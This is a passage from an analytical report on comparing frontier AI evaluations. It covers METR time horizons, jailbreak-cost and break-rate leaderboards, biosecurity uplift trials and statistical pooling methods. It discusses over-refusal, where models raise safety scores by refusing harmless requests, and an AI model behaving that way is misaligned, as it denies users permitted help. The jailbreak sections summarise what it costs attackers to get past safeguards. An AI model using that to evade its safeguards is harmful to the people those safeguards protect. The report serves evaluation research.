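| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| GPT-4 (1106 version) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| GPT-4 (0314 version) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |

These models ranked in the same order on the old and new tasks, but the gaps between them changed. Opus 4.5's horizon was 2.1 times GPT-5's on the old tasks and 1.5 times on the new ones.

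Re-running models on a new version of a test matters because readers will otherwise compare results from different versions. On the old tasks, GPT-5's horizon was 21% longer than Opus 4.1's. Comparing GPT-5's new estimate with Opus 4.1's old one would make it look 88% longer. METR re-ran only 14 of its 33 models. Of the other 19, some were no longer available, some of the oldest would have needed major changes to the harness, and others had been too far behind the leaders to affect the trend.

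METR notes that the new estimates generally fall within the old confidence intervals. This offers limited reassurance because the intervals allow for an entirely different set of tasks, but 155 of the 228 tasks came from the old suite. The new estimates should therefore have been closer to the old ones than the intervals required.

The new tasks also made progress look faster. Since 2023, the time horizon of the leading models had doubled every 165 days under version 1.0 and every 131 days under version 1.1. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, because it had no strict rule for selecting them. It considers the new suite better and accepts a slight change in what it is estimating. This would give the developers of a core outcome set a reason to define the kinds of tasks that belong in a test and to put the version number next to every score.

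Estimates can change even when the tasks stay the same. In March, METR (2026) reported fixing a mistake in regularization, a statistical technique that limits how closely a curve fits the data. The fix shortened recent models' horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on those of earlier models. The figures in the table above predate the fix. METR could correct old results without rerunning any models, because it had kept the data.

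### One protocol in two places

When METR changed its tasks, it also replaced its own testing software, Vivaria, with AISI's open-source Inspect. To separate the effects of the two changes, it ran five models on the old tasks with both Vivaria and Inspect.

Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 122 minutes with Vivaria and 164 with Inspect, while o3's was 94 with Vivaria and 78 with Inspect. These differences were small compared with the confidence intervals. When METR compared the scores task by task, two of the five models, GPT-4o and o3, did significantly better with Vivaria. METR suspects that these two models were somewhat sensitive to the harness, including its prompts. On the new tasks, three models had horizons that differed by at most three minutes between the two systems.

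This is encouraging for efforts to have several organizations run the same protocol, but it was an easy case. One team ran both systems, knew the tasks well and could investigate any discrepancy. Two organizations would also have to agree on things like which runs count as cheating.

OpenAI and Anthropic each ran safety tests on the other's models in 2025, and national AI institutes have carried out joint tests. Such exercises are more useful for comparing models when every organization tests every model, because each can then compare them under its own conditions. If one organization tests only model A and the other tests only model B, a difference in results could come from the models or the testers.

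Testing just one model in common takes less work. Suppose one tester scores model A at 60% and another scores model B at 50%. Both also test model C, which scores 45% with the first tester and 35% with the second. The first tester's setup seems to add 10 points, which would account for A's entire lead. This assumes that the setup helps all three models equally. METR's results for GPT-4o and o3 are a reason to check that assumption with more than one common model.

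When developers test each other's models, each company probably knows less about how to get the best performance from its competitor's model than from its own. It could therefore run the same test on both and still elicit more from its own. This would make its own model look riskier in a test of dangerous capabilities and better in a test of useful skills.

### Models too capable for the shared tasks

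METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with version 1.1. When a model completes nearly all of the longest tasks, METR has little evidence about the task length at which the model's success rate would fall to 50%.

The effect is visible in METR's 2026 evaluations of Anthropic's models. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model had solved before, and METR could not establish an upper limit on the model's capabilities. In September, METR (2026) ran only a few tests of its own on Mythos 5.1 and based its assessment mainly on background trends and information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member.

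By November, METR (2026) had judged Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results can be checked. It based this judgment mainly on one AI research task and additional information from Anthropic. When its own measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol failed, METR likewise relied on benchmark scores from OpenAI.

These assessments may well be right, but they don't compare the models on a shared test. The scores the companies supplied could differ in budget, harness and anything else that makes developers' reports hard to compare. The companies also had some control over publication. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summaries of Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 before METR signed off on them. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve the post on GPT-5.6 Sol, though METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result.

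Outside testers may also have too little time to run a shared protocol. A full time-horizon evaluation takes METR at least one to two weeks. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some outside testers now get days instead of weeks with a model before its release, and that larger tests are becoming too expensive to build and run.

METR has since extended its tests, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented new results in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and didn't consider any of them useful. Tasks like this cover abilities the older suite missed,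 but the scores would be harder for another organization to reproduce, because its researchers might have different standards for what is useful.

### What it costs to break a model's safeguards

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes a shared test of safeguards by FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley. In July 2026, FAR.AI tested four models under identical conditions, sending several hundred thousand prompts in all. The outcome was an estimate of how much an attacker using FAR.AI's tools would have to spend to find a "universal jailbreak", which FAR.AI defines as an attack that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a risk area, such as cyber.

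| Model | Developer | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | None found; more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | None found; more than $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | Less than $300 |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | $58 across all areas; $24 for cyber alone |

A cost is easier to interpret than a percentage because a reader can consider whether a particular kind of attacker could afford it. Small details of the method also could not account for the gap between $58 and $14,000.

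FAR.AI's results don't show which of the two strongest models costs more to break, because its figure of $14,000 is a lower bound for both. One might cost $20,000 to break and the other $2 million. A failed search can give a lower bound. Suppose testers try 3,000 randomly generated attacks at $10 each and none works. They can be 95% confident that fewer than about one attack in 1,000 would work, so an attacker who searched the same way should expect to spend at least $10,000. Raising the bound tenfold would cost the testers about ten times as much.

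The ranking might also change with a more skilled attacker, because expertise may help more against some products than others. FAR.AI's headline figures assume an attacker who makes little effort. For some models, an expert who learned from earlier attempts could find about ten times as many universal jailbreaks.

FAR.AI points out that its figures measure how hard an attack is to find, and are not market prices. Once someone shares an attack, others can use it for almost nothing until the developer blocks it. The figures also don't measure how much harm the model could help with after its safeguards fail, so a weak model that costs $58 to break may be less dangerous than a very capable one that costs $14,000.

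### The chance of a break in one attempt

Gray Swan's benchmarks for chemical and biological misuse instead report the chance that an attack gets past a model's safeguards in one attempt. Each benchmark covers 54 models, and Gray Swan keeps the test items private so they stay out of training data.

The two outcomes can rank the same models in opposite orders. Suppose testers try 100 attacks on each of two models, with each attack tried on the same 100 harmful requests. Against model X, every attack works on two requests. Against model Y, one attack works on 80 requests and the other 99 never work. The break rate is 2% for X and 0.8% for Y, so Y looks safer on Gray Swan's kind of measure. But only Y has a universal jailbreak, so X looks safer on FAR.AI's kind. An attacker who needs one answer would prefer to target X, and one who needs help with a long project would prefer Y.

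Gray Swan's newest reports cover later models than the four that FAR.AI tested, but they allow a rough comparison between two developers. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had break rates of 1.4% for chemical misuse and 2.9% for biological misuse, compared with 5.7% and 6.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. OpenAI did better than Google, as it had in FAR.AI's test. This is weak evidence that the two tests agree, because the models were different and two developers could easily come out in the same order by chance. A proper check would compare both tests' results on the same versions of at least a dozen models.

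In FAR.AI's test, OpenAI's model cost at least 46 times as much to break as Google's, but Gray Swan's break rates for the newer pair differ by a factor of two to four. Improvements in Google's safeguards could explain some of this discrepancy. Some of it probably arises because the tests measure different outcomes, since a model can resist most individual attacks and still have one reusable weakness.

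Even low break rates matter if an attacker keeps trying. Over 50 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 51% at a break rate of 1.4% and about 95% at 5.7%.

Gray Swan also runs public contests, where the success rate depends heavily on whether attempts or participants are counted. Participants in its November 2026 contest broke a model's safeguards in 2.8% of their 5.7 million attempts, but 26% of participants (1,179 of 4,508) succeeded at least once. Gray Swan counts each user message in the contest as an attempt and ranks the models by break rate per attempt, from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Its benchmarks include attacks that span several messages, so contest and benchmark rates may not be comparable even though Gray Swan produced both.

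AISI has used another outcome, the time needed to break the safeguards. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reported that this time rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours in six months for some models, although AISI broke every system it tested. Hours of expert work are a natural measure for a team of skilled attackers, but they depend on who is on the team. Another organization with the same tools should find FAR.AI's automated costs easier to reproduce.

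A reader therefore can't convert dollars into hours or into a break rate, even when all three testers are competent and independent of the developers. The simplest remedy would be for each tester to keep its preferred measure and add a common one, such as the percentage of requests on which the best attack succeeded after a fixed amount of spending.

### A minimal standard for safeguards

FAR.AI published a proposed Minimal Standard for Safeguards alongside its leaderboard, setting out the attacks that a leading model should be able to withstand. FAR.AI built the standard entirely from defenses that at least some developers already use in their products, so a company that falls short can't easily argue that the requirement is impossible to meet.

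Unlike a core outcome set, the standard specifies how good a result must be. A pass mark helps a government decide which models to buy or examine more closely, and FAR.AI suggests both uses. It is less useful for comparing two models that pass. FAR.AI also says that passing does not certify a model as secure, because the test covers a representative set of attacks, not every existing attack.

FAR.AI plans to raise the standard as attacks and defenses develop. A model that passed in 2026 might then fail in 2027 without having changed, so a claim to meet the standard would need a version number, as a METR time horizon does. FAR.AI held back some of its attacks, which should make it harder for developers to prepare for the exact test but also prevents outsiders from fully repeating it.

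A standard based only on resistance to attacks has another gap, because a model that refused every question about chemistry would pass easily but be useless to chemists. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* therefore recommends that developers report results on shared benchmarks together with the false-positive rate, which is how often the safeguards block harmless requests. Together, these results would show whether one developer's safeguards were stronger than another's or only set to refuse more.

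## Randomized trials of what a model adds to a person's ability

Unlike benchmarks, cyber ranges and jailbreak tests, which score a model's output, uplift studies measure what people achieve with the model's help. An uplift study that randomly assigns who gets the model has the same design as a drug trial.

A high benchmark score doesn't show how much a model helps people. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that the company's Beam model scored 52% on a virology test on which human experts scored 21.1%. But Reflection AI notes that the test doesn't directly measure how much the model would improve anyone's laboratory work. A novice may not know what to ask, fail to notice a wrong answer, or lack the manual skill to use a correct one.

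### How an uplift trial works

Researchers decide whose ability they want to study and recruit similar people, such as students with a little training in biology. They then randomly assign participants to work with or without the model. If participants could choose, the most capable might prefer the model, and researchers couldn't separate the model's contribution from the participants' own ability.

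The group with the chatbot and the group without it attempt the same task for the same length of time. The task has to be a safe stand-in for the harmful one, or a written plan that nobody carries out. Graders score the results without knowing which group produced them. Participants always know whether they have a chatbot, because there is no placebo for one.

Comparing uplift results therefore requires knowing everything needed to compare benchmark scores, plus the comparator, which is whatever the control group had instead of the model.

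### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. The trial recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. It randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to the internet and to chatbots from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with safety classifiers off, and the other 76 to have access only to the internet. Participants worked alone on five tasks that stand in for the steps of building a virus.

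The primary outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four people in the chatbot group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did so. The ratio of the chatbot group's success rate to the internet group's was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from chatbots cutting the success rate by about three quarters to multiplying it by 2.6.

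The interval is wide because only nine people succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without chatbots and 40.4% with them. A trial with so few successes would usually miss even a doubling of the odds of success, so this result doesn't show that the chatbots were useless.

The other outcomes suggest a modest benefit. On one task, growing cells, 68.8% of the chatbot group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the controls (p = 0.059). The researchers also split four of the tasks into 22 steps, and more of the chatbot group than of the controls completed the step in 21 of the 22 comparisons. An analysis that pooled all five tasks estimated a 1.42-fold gain on a typical task (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), but the researchers devised it after seeing the results. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot.

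### Novices at a computer

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices chatbots of about the same generation and also compared chatbot access with internet access alone, but participants did all the work on a computer. Ten people without a science background answered written questions, and 47 with scientific training and programming experience worked on longer design and coding problems. Participants had up to 13 hours for some tasks.

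The headline figure, that novices with chatbots were "4.16× more accurate", is an odds ratio. Accuracy itself rose from about 5% to over 17%, which is roughly 3.5 times as high. The evidence is also weaker than one would expect from the number of answers, because ten people gave all the written ones. They alternated between working with and without chatbots in a fixed order, and only the assignment for the longer problems was random.

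Novices with chatbots did no better on one long virology problem, scoring 53.4% compared with 58.2% for novices without them. All participants had received the published paper describing the key method. Zhang and colleagues think this made the task a reading exercise rather than a search for information. An instruction accidentally left out of the task and some refusals also affected the result.

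People using the models often did worse than the models alone. On a molecular biology test, novices with chatbots scored 25.3%, while models by themselves scored 49.2%. On Humanity's Last Exam, however, the assisted novices scored 27.8%, compared with 21.1% for the best model. A model's benchmark score can therefore overestimate or underestimate what a novice will achieve with it.

The two studies had similar users, chatbots and comparators but different results. Accuracy more than tripled on the computer tasks, but completion of the laboratory tasks didn't detectably improve. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, advises against directly comparing uplift estimates from written tests, computer analyses and laboratory work. It recommends measuring information gathering, planning, troubleshooting, physical execution and recovery from failure separately.

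### Attack plans graded by experts

The biggest recent study, by Amazon and the research firm Nemesys Insights, measured planning. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), 527 non-experts drafted plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, with or without a model that Amazon had not yet released. The control group had internet access. At least four experts rated each plan without knowing whether its author had used the model. The researchers balanced the groups for previous experience with AI but don't say that they assigned people at random.

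They set a rule for "material" uplift in advance. At least one rating had to improve by a statistically significant amount and by at least 10% of its scale, both when people wrote a plan from scratch with the model and when they used it to revise an existing plan. Only the radiological results met the rule. Amazon then changed the model's training and filters, and the model no longer met the rule on a retest.

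The same experts rated 69% of the model-assisted chemical plans and 68% of the radiological plans as showing expert-level instruction. A company that reported only the quality of instruction would have ranked the two risks equally, although the model materially improved what people could plan in only one of the two areas.

The revision test compares people's first-day plans, written without the model, with the same people's second-day plans, revised with it. No group revised its plans without the model, so some of the improvement could have come from the extra day's work. Requiring an improvement in the from-scratch comparison as well gives some protection against a false alarm.

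### Small trials in developers' reports

Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes a trial that Anthropic ran with groups of 8 to 10 people. Participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, using either the internet alone or the internet and a version of Claude without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans with a rubric. The institute listed no such trials at six other developers as of July 2025.

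Results from trials this small are unstable. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) collects published results and expresses each as the assisted group's score divided by the control group's. For drafting such plans, the ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 2.1 in Anthropic's report on that model. A second trial, in the company's next report, gave 1.5 for the same model and 2.5 for the newer Claude Opus 4. Changes in the trial may explain the drop from 2.1 to 1.5, but chance could easily have produced it too. Opus 4 looks like a small advance on its predecessor if its ratio is compared with the first trial's 2.1, but a large one if compared with the second trial's 1.5.

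Anthropic's June 2026 report on Claude Mythos 5 covers a trial in which seven chemists with PhDs had the model and three had only the internet. External experts graded their work. Anthropic calls the uplift over the controls significant but gives no figure for it in the chemistry results. Even a complete split, with all seven assisted chemists outscoring all three controls, would occur by chance 1 time in 120 (about 0.8%) if the model were useless.

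For a biological counterpart, Anthropic formed five three-person teams and described no control group. In a separate exercise on protecting crops, six biologists each worked with an AI specialist and Mythos 5 for 16 hours. Graders estimated that the resulting strategies would have taken 72.5 working days on average without AI. The difference is large, but it rests on a guess because no team did the work without AI. Two of the three teams without a plant-disease specialist beat all three teams that had one, which would happen one time in five if specialist knowledge made no difference. This result also compares only teams that had the model.

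Reflection AI instead compared its model, Beam, with a rival model, Kimi K3, in a 20-person trial using a five-hour task graded with a rubric. The difference was not statistically significant, and the data included one outlier.

| Study | Participants | Comparator | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Internet only | Completion of three laboratory tasks | 5.2% with chatbots, 6.6% without |
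| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Internet only | Accuracy on computer-based tasks | Over 17% with chatbots, about 5% without |
| Gupta and colleagues | 527 non-experts | Internet only, or own earlier plan | Expert ratings of plans | Material uplift in one of four areas |
| Anthropic, chemistry | 10 chemists | Internet only | Rubric score | "Significant" uplift, no figure |
| Anthropic, crop protection | 6 two-person teams | Graders' estimate of work without AI | Time | 16 hours against 72.5 working days |
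| Reflection AI | 20 people | Rival model | Rubric score | No significant difference |

### One result in three measures

Even trials with the same task and comparator can look different if researchers summarize the results differently. Suppose 10% of the control group and 25% of the assisted group complete a task. The gain is 15 percentage points, and the ratio of the success rates is 25/10, or 2.5. The odds ratio divides the assisted group's successes per failure (25/75) by the control group's (10/90), which gives 3.0.

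Suppose one developer's policy requires extra safeguards if a model raises success by at least 20 percentage points, and another's requires them if it at least doubles success. This model would need extra safeguards only under the second policy. On an easier task, where success rises from 60% to 85%, it would need them only under the first.

| Control group | Assisted group | Gain (percentage points) | Ratio | Odds ratio |
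|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, internet only | 25% | 15 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| 20%, older model | 25% | 5 | 1.25 | 1.3 |
| 60%, easier task | 85% | 25 | 1.4 | 3.8 |

The maximum possible ratio also depends on the control group. If 60% of controls succeed, the ratio cannot exceed 1.67. If no controls succeed, a single assisted success makes the ratio infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues would treat an infinite ratio as a warning that the model gives people a new capability, but in a small trial one participant who succeeded by luck could trigger that warning.

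The ratio works poorly for comparing rubric scores across tasks, although its supporters favor it partly because it has no units and so should allow such comparisons. If the model raises the average score from 20 points to 40, the ratio is 2. If the test then gains an easy section in which everyone earns 20 more points, the averages become 40 and 60, and the ratio falls to 1.5 even though the model helps just as much as before. Developers should report both groups' results so that readers can calculate any of the three measures.

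### The choice of comparator

In the second row of the table, the control group has an older model instead of only the internet. The assisted group does exactly as well as before, but all three measures of uplift shrink.

A series of such comparisons can hide a large change. If 10% of people succeed without a model, and each of four successive models raises the success rate by a quarter, about 24% succeed with the newest one. The ratio in each trial is only 1.25, but people with the newest model succeed almost two and a half times as often as people with none.

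There is still a good argument for comparing a new model with an existing one. Reflection AI, which releases its models' weights publicly, assesses whether a release adds risk beyond comparable open models. An attacker who can already download Kimi K3 gains little from a second model that is no better. An internet-only control group is also becoming artificial, since researchers now have to block AI tools to create one. Hong and colleagues blocked chatbots and AI search summaries on the controls' devices and network, but four of the 76 controls still reported occasional use of AI.

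An internet-only control group shows how much AI as a whole has changed people's ability, while a control group with the best model already available shows what one release adds. A trial with both groups would let readers compare developers on either measure, but it would need more participants.

### Preregistration and the primary outcome

Hong and colleagues preregistered the trial, filing a dated plan before participants began. Had they been free to choose their main result afterwards, they could have picked cell growth among people who attended nearly every session, where 79.7% of the chatbot group and 62.5% of the controls succeeded (p = 0.025). The trial would then have appeared to show clear uplift. Audits of medical trials found many cases in which researchers had switched the main result in this way.

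*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends that researchers register the protocol and analysis plan publicly, choose a single primary outcome, and say in advance how large an effect would matter in practice. If they have to change an outcome, it recommends reporting results for both the original and the revised version. Hong and colleagues changed an outcome after their trial ended, cutting the yield required for one task to a fifth of the original figure because the materials they had supplied made the original hard to reach. They didn't yet know which participants were in which group, so they couldn't have chosen the new threshold to favor either group.

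The guidelines also give a form for stating results that would work well as a shared definition. A claim should name the population, the task, the kind of AI access, the comparator, the effect size with its confidence interval, and the study period. In this form, the laboratory trial's result would be: among novices attempting three core laboratory tasks, access to mid-2025 chatbots changed the completion rate by a factor of 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) compared with the internet alone, over eight weeks.

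Researchers disagree about how strong the evidence of uplift must be. The guidelines recommend p < 0.005 for new claims, because false positives could set bad precedents in a young field. Vaccaro and colleagues think missing a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm, so they would keep p < 0.05, use lenient corrections for testing many outcomes, and recruit enough people to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that matters for safety.

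With 100 people in each group and true success rates of 10% and 25%, a trial would detect the difference about 80% of the time at p < 0.05 but only about half the time at p < 0.005. For a decision about safeguards, the more lenient threshold seems better, since a developer can repeat a trial after a false alarm but may not be able to recall a released model. A result that reaches neither threshold shouldn't count as evidence of safety. Vaccaro and colleagues instead propose equivalence testing, in which researchers must show that the effect lies within limits they set in advance.

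### Should uplift be the central measure of safety?

Vaccaro and colleagues argue that every developer should treat what a model adds to a person's ability as a core measure. Companies already write their safety policies in these terms. OpenAI's, for example, refers to "meaningful counterfactual assistance" for novices. Benchmarks don't measure that, and their scores often rise just because models become generally more capable. Experts who attack a model typically stop once it produces something harmful and rarely check what a person could have done without the model. Vaccaro and colleagues propose trials with three conditions: people alone, the model alone, and people with the model. The model-alone condition would show whether participants contributed anything or just copied the model's answer.

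The number of people these trials require is a serious obstacle. Gupta and colleagues invited over 7,000 people to get 527 usable participants and needed 67 experts to grade the plans. A trial also needs more people when success is rare. To have a 95% chance of detecting a fivefold increase at p < 0.05, researchers need roughly 30 people in each group if 10% of controls succeed, but about 220 if 2% do. According to the guidelines, finding out whether novices and experts benefit differently takes about four times as many people as finding an average effect. Yet *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* recommends separate results for different groups, partly because a small relative gain for a well-equipped state could matter more than a large one for a lone novice.

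Trials are also slow. OpenAI released GPT-5 on day 28 of the laboratory trial, so the treatment changed partway through. The results appeared six months after the last session, and by late 2026 all three companies had far more capable models. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest predicting uplift from benchmark scores and running trials only as spot checks or in cases where the forecast is worrying. Fitting such a prediction would require many comparable trials, but the few available ones measured different outcomes, and benchmark scores would have poorly predicted who completed the laboratory tasks.

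The hardest objection to the stand-in tasks is that nobody can ethically test whether people who do better on a safe task would also do better at making a weapon. Vaccaro and colleagues propose scoring tasks for similarity and checking whether uplift on one safe task predicts uplift on another, but they are inconsistent about what counts as a good prediction. They suggest in the main text that one task should explain at least 25% of the variation in another, but in the appendix they suggest a correlation of 0.25, which would explain only about 6%. Even a strong link between safe tasks might not extend to a harmful one, where people also have to obtain materials and avoid the police.

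Uplift trials are too slow and expensive to replace benchmarks for every release. They are most useful when a decision depends on what people can do with a model, such as whether it needs stronger safeguards before novices can use it. Developers could share the cost by running one trial with several models, a common control group and the same primary outcome. This would also let readers compare the models directly.

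## Statistical methods for combining unlike results

Developers rarely run the same trial or the same test, so anyone comparing their models mostly has results obtained in different ways. Statisticians have methods for combining such results, and some put scores from different tests on one scale. If these methods worked well enough, developers would have less need to agree on definitions in advance.

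### Averaging studies that disagree

The combined estimate in a meta-analysis is a weighted average. A study's weight is usually 1 divided by the square of its standard error, so precise studies count for more. The simplest version assumes that all the studies estimate the same true effect and that their results differ only by chance.

Cochran's Q tests this assumption. For each study, the analyst takes the distance between its estimate and the weighted average, divides it by the study's standard error and squares the result. Q is the sum of these squares. If only chance separates the studies, Q should be close to its degrees of freedom, which is the number of studies minus one. A related statistic, I², is roughly the share of the variation between estimates that chance doesn't explain:

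I² = (Q − degrees of freedom) / Q

A negative result counts as zero.

Suppose three groups measure how much the same chatbot helps novices and get effects of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, each with a standard error of 0.1. The average is 0.53, Q is 24.7 on 2 degrees of freedom, and I² is 92%. Chance alone would produce a Q this large less than once in 200,000 times.

The average of 0.53 means little here because the three groups almost certainly measured different effects. Perhaps the first group's controls had an older chatbot and the third group's had only the internet. In that case, the average doesn't estimate the chatbot's effect relative to either one. It also depends on how many studies of each kind researchers happened to run. A fourth study with a result of 0.9 would raise the average to 0.63 without any change in the chatbot.

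Random-effects meta-analysis allows each study to have its own true effect and estimates the average and spread of those effects. In the example, the average is still 0.53, but with the most common method its 95% confidence interval widens from 0.42–0.65 to 0.14–0.93. The true effects have an estimated standard deviation of 0.34, so the true effect in a new study could be anywhere from about −0.1 to 1.2. This summary is fairer, but it wouldn't help anyone decide whether the chatbot needs stronger safeguards. To explain the spread, researchers would need many more than three studies and would have to know how those studies differed.

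I² also depends on how precise the studies are. If the standard errors in the example were 0.3 instead of 0.1, the same three estimates would give an I² of only 27%. Some AI tests contain thousands of questions, which can make I² high even when the differences in scores are too small to matter to most readers. For example, three tests with 8,400 questions each and scores of 70%, 71% and 72% would have an I² of 75%.

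### Effects without units

Studies often use different scales, so meta-analysts convert the results to standardized mean differences. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the units but makes the result depend on who took part. Suppose a chatbot raises scores on the same rubric by 10 points in two trials. The effect is 1.0 in a trial that recruits only undergraduates, whose scores have a standard deviation of 10, but 0.4 in a trial that recruits everyone from novices to PhDs, whose scores have a standard deviation of 25.

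A worse failure occurs when the scales measure different things. Suppose one trial grades written plans, another counts completed laboratory steps, and both find an effect of 0.5. Q and I² would be zero and the pooled estimate would look precise, but it would describe neither planning nor laboratory work. I² is calculated only from the effect sizes and their precision, so it cannot show that the trials measured different outcomes. The difference between outcomes matters in practice because chatbots helped novices in the computer-based biology trial but did not detectably help them in the laboratory one.

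With benchmark scores, it isn't obvious which standard deviation to use. An analyst could take the spread across questions, across repeated runs or across the models on a leaderboard. If the analyst uses the spread across models, adding a dozen weak models to the leaderboard would shrink the standardized gap between the two best.

### How uncertain a benchmark score is

Meta-analysis needs a correct standard error for every result, and AI researchers often don't give one. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) cites a survey of over 400 papers on benchmarks, of which only 16% reported any statistics.

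The right standard error depends on which kind of accuracy is being claimed. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is how well a model does on the questions in a particular test, from generalized accuracy, which is how well it would do on all questions of that kind.

Suppose two models each score 50% on 100 tasks. Model X always solves 50 of the tasks and never solves the others, while Model Y has an even chance of solving each one. If testers rerun the tasks, X will score exactly 50% again, so its benchmark accuracy is certain. But a new set of 100 similar tasks might contain 45 or 55 that X can solve, so the standard error of its generalized accuracy is 5 percentage points, and repeated runs can't reduce it. For Y, the standard error of both kinds of accuracy is 5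 points with one run per task and 1.6 points with ten.

Real tests differ in this way too. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of AI 800-3, describes two sets of reasoning questions on which a group of models averaged about 83%. On word problems about simple tables, the models answered more consistently when a question was repeated, but their performance varied more from question to question. The reverse was true on questions about whether an argument was logically valid.

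Keller and colleagues estimate generalized accuracy with generalized linear mixed models, which treat the questions as a sample and estimate how difficult each question is. They tested the approach on 22 leading models and three benchmarks. The accuracy estimates were similar to simple averages, but the confidence intervals were often narrower. Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A developer could then truthfully report that its model beat a rival on a benchmark, even though the result was weak evidence that the model was better at that kind of task.

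The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions. Any claim about generalized accuracy also assumes that the questions represent a larger set. That is doubtful for many safety tests, because experts pick tasks that are interesting and easy to grade, and nobody has a list of all possible cyberattacks to sample from. More data won't correct a grader's bias. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* warns especially against running statistical tests on AI judges' raw scores, and offers tests that correct for a judge's bias.

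Developers can also reduce the standard error of a comparison by testing their models on the same tasks. Suppose two models each score about 50% on 100 tasks, with a standard error of 5 points. If the tasks are different, the standard error of the gap between the scores is 7.1 points. If the tasks are the same and the models' results on them have a correlation of 0.7, the standard error falls to 3.9 points, because hard tasks lower both scores and so have less effect on the gap. To get the same precision with different tasks, each developer would need more than 330 of them.

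### Item response theory

Item response theory, which researchers developed for educational and psychological tests, estimates a test-taker's level and each question's difficulty together. Its usual form for AI tests is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's level, b is the item's difficulty, and a is its discrimination, meaning how sharply the chance of success rises as a model's level passes the item's difficulty.

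| Model's level minus item's difficulty | Chance of success if a = 1 | Chance of success if a = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 27% | 12% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 88% |

METR's time-horizon curve has the same form and uses the logarithm of a task's length as the measure of difficulty. Item response theory instead infers difficulty from the models' own results, so it needs results from many models. It can then estimate two models' levels on the same scale even if they answered different questions.

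Evaluators can also use the formula to choose items. An item's information is a² × P × (1 − P), which is highest when the model has an even chance of success. An item with a = 2 provides 1 unit of information when the chance of success is 50%, but only 0.19 units when it is 95%. Ten well-matched items can therefore be as informative as about fifty easy ones.

### Eight safety benchmarks and 192 models

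*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to eight safety benchmarks and 192 models. Two of the four authors work at AISI, which published the study in August. The benchmarks contain 5,255 items, including harmful requests that a model should refuse, harmless requests that look harmful, and questions that invite false answers.

A single underlying factor explained 47% of the variance between models, and three factors explained 77%. If all the benchmarks measured one quality called safety, the first factor would explain most of the variance.

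| Factor | Benchmarks | Grader |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB, OR-Bench-Hard | Language models |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | A text-scoring model; a classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | Matching of set phrases |

A benchmark's stated purpose did not always predict its factor. Do-Not-Answer and AdvBench both test whether a model refuses harmful requests, but neither fell under the same factor as the other refusal tests. OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards a model for answering harmless requests, had a strong negative correlation with HarmBench and SORRY-Bench. A developer could therefore raise a model's average safety score by making it refuse more requests, including harmless ones.

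The three factors also match the three kinds of grader, so some of the separation may come from the grading rather than the models' behavior. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues describe their names for the factors as summaries, not validated concepts, and could not determine whether there are two factors or three.

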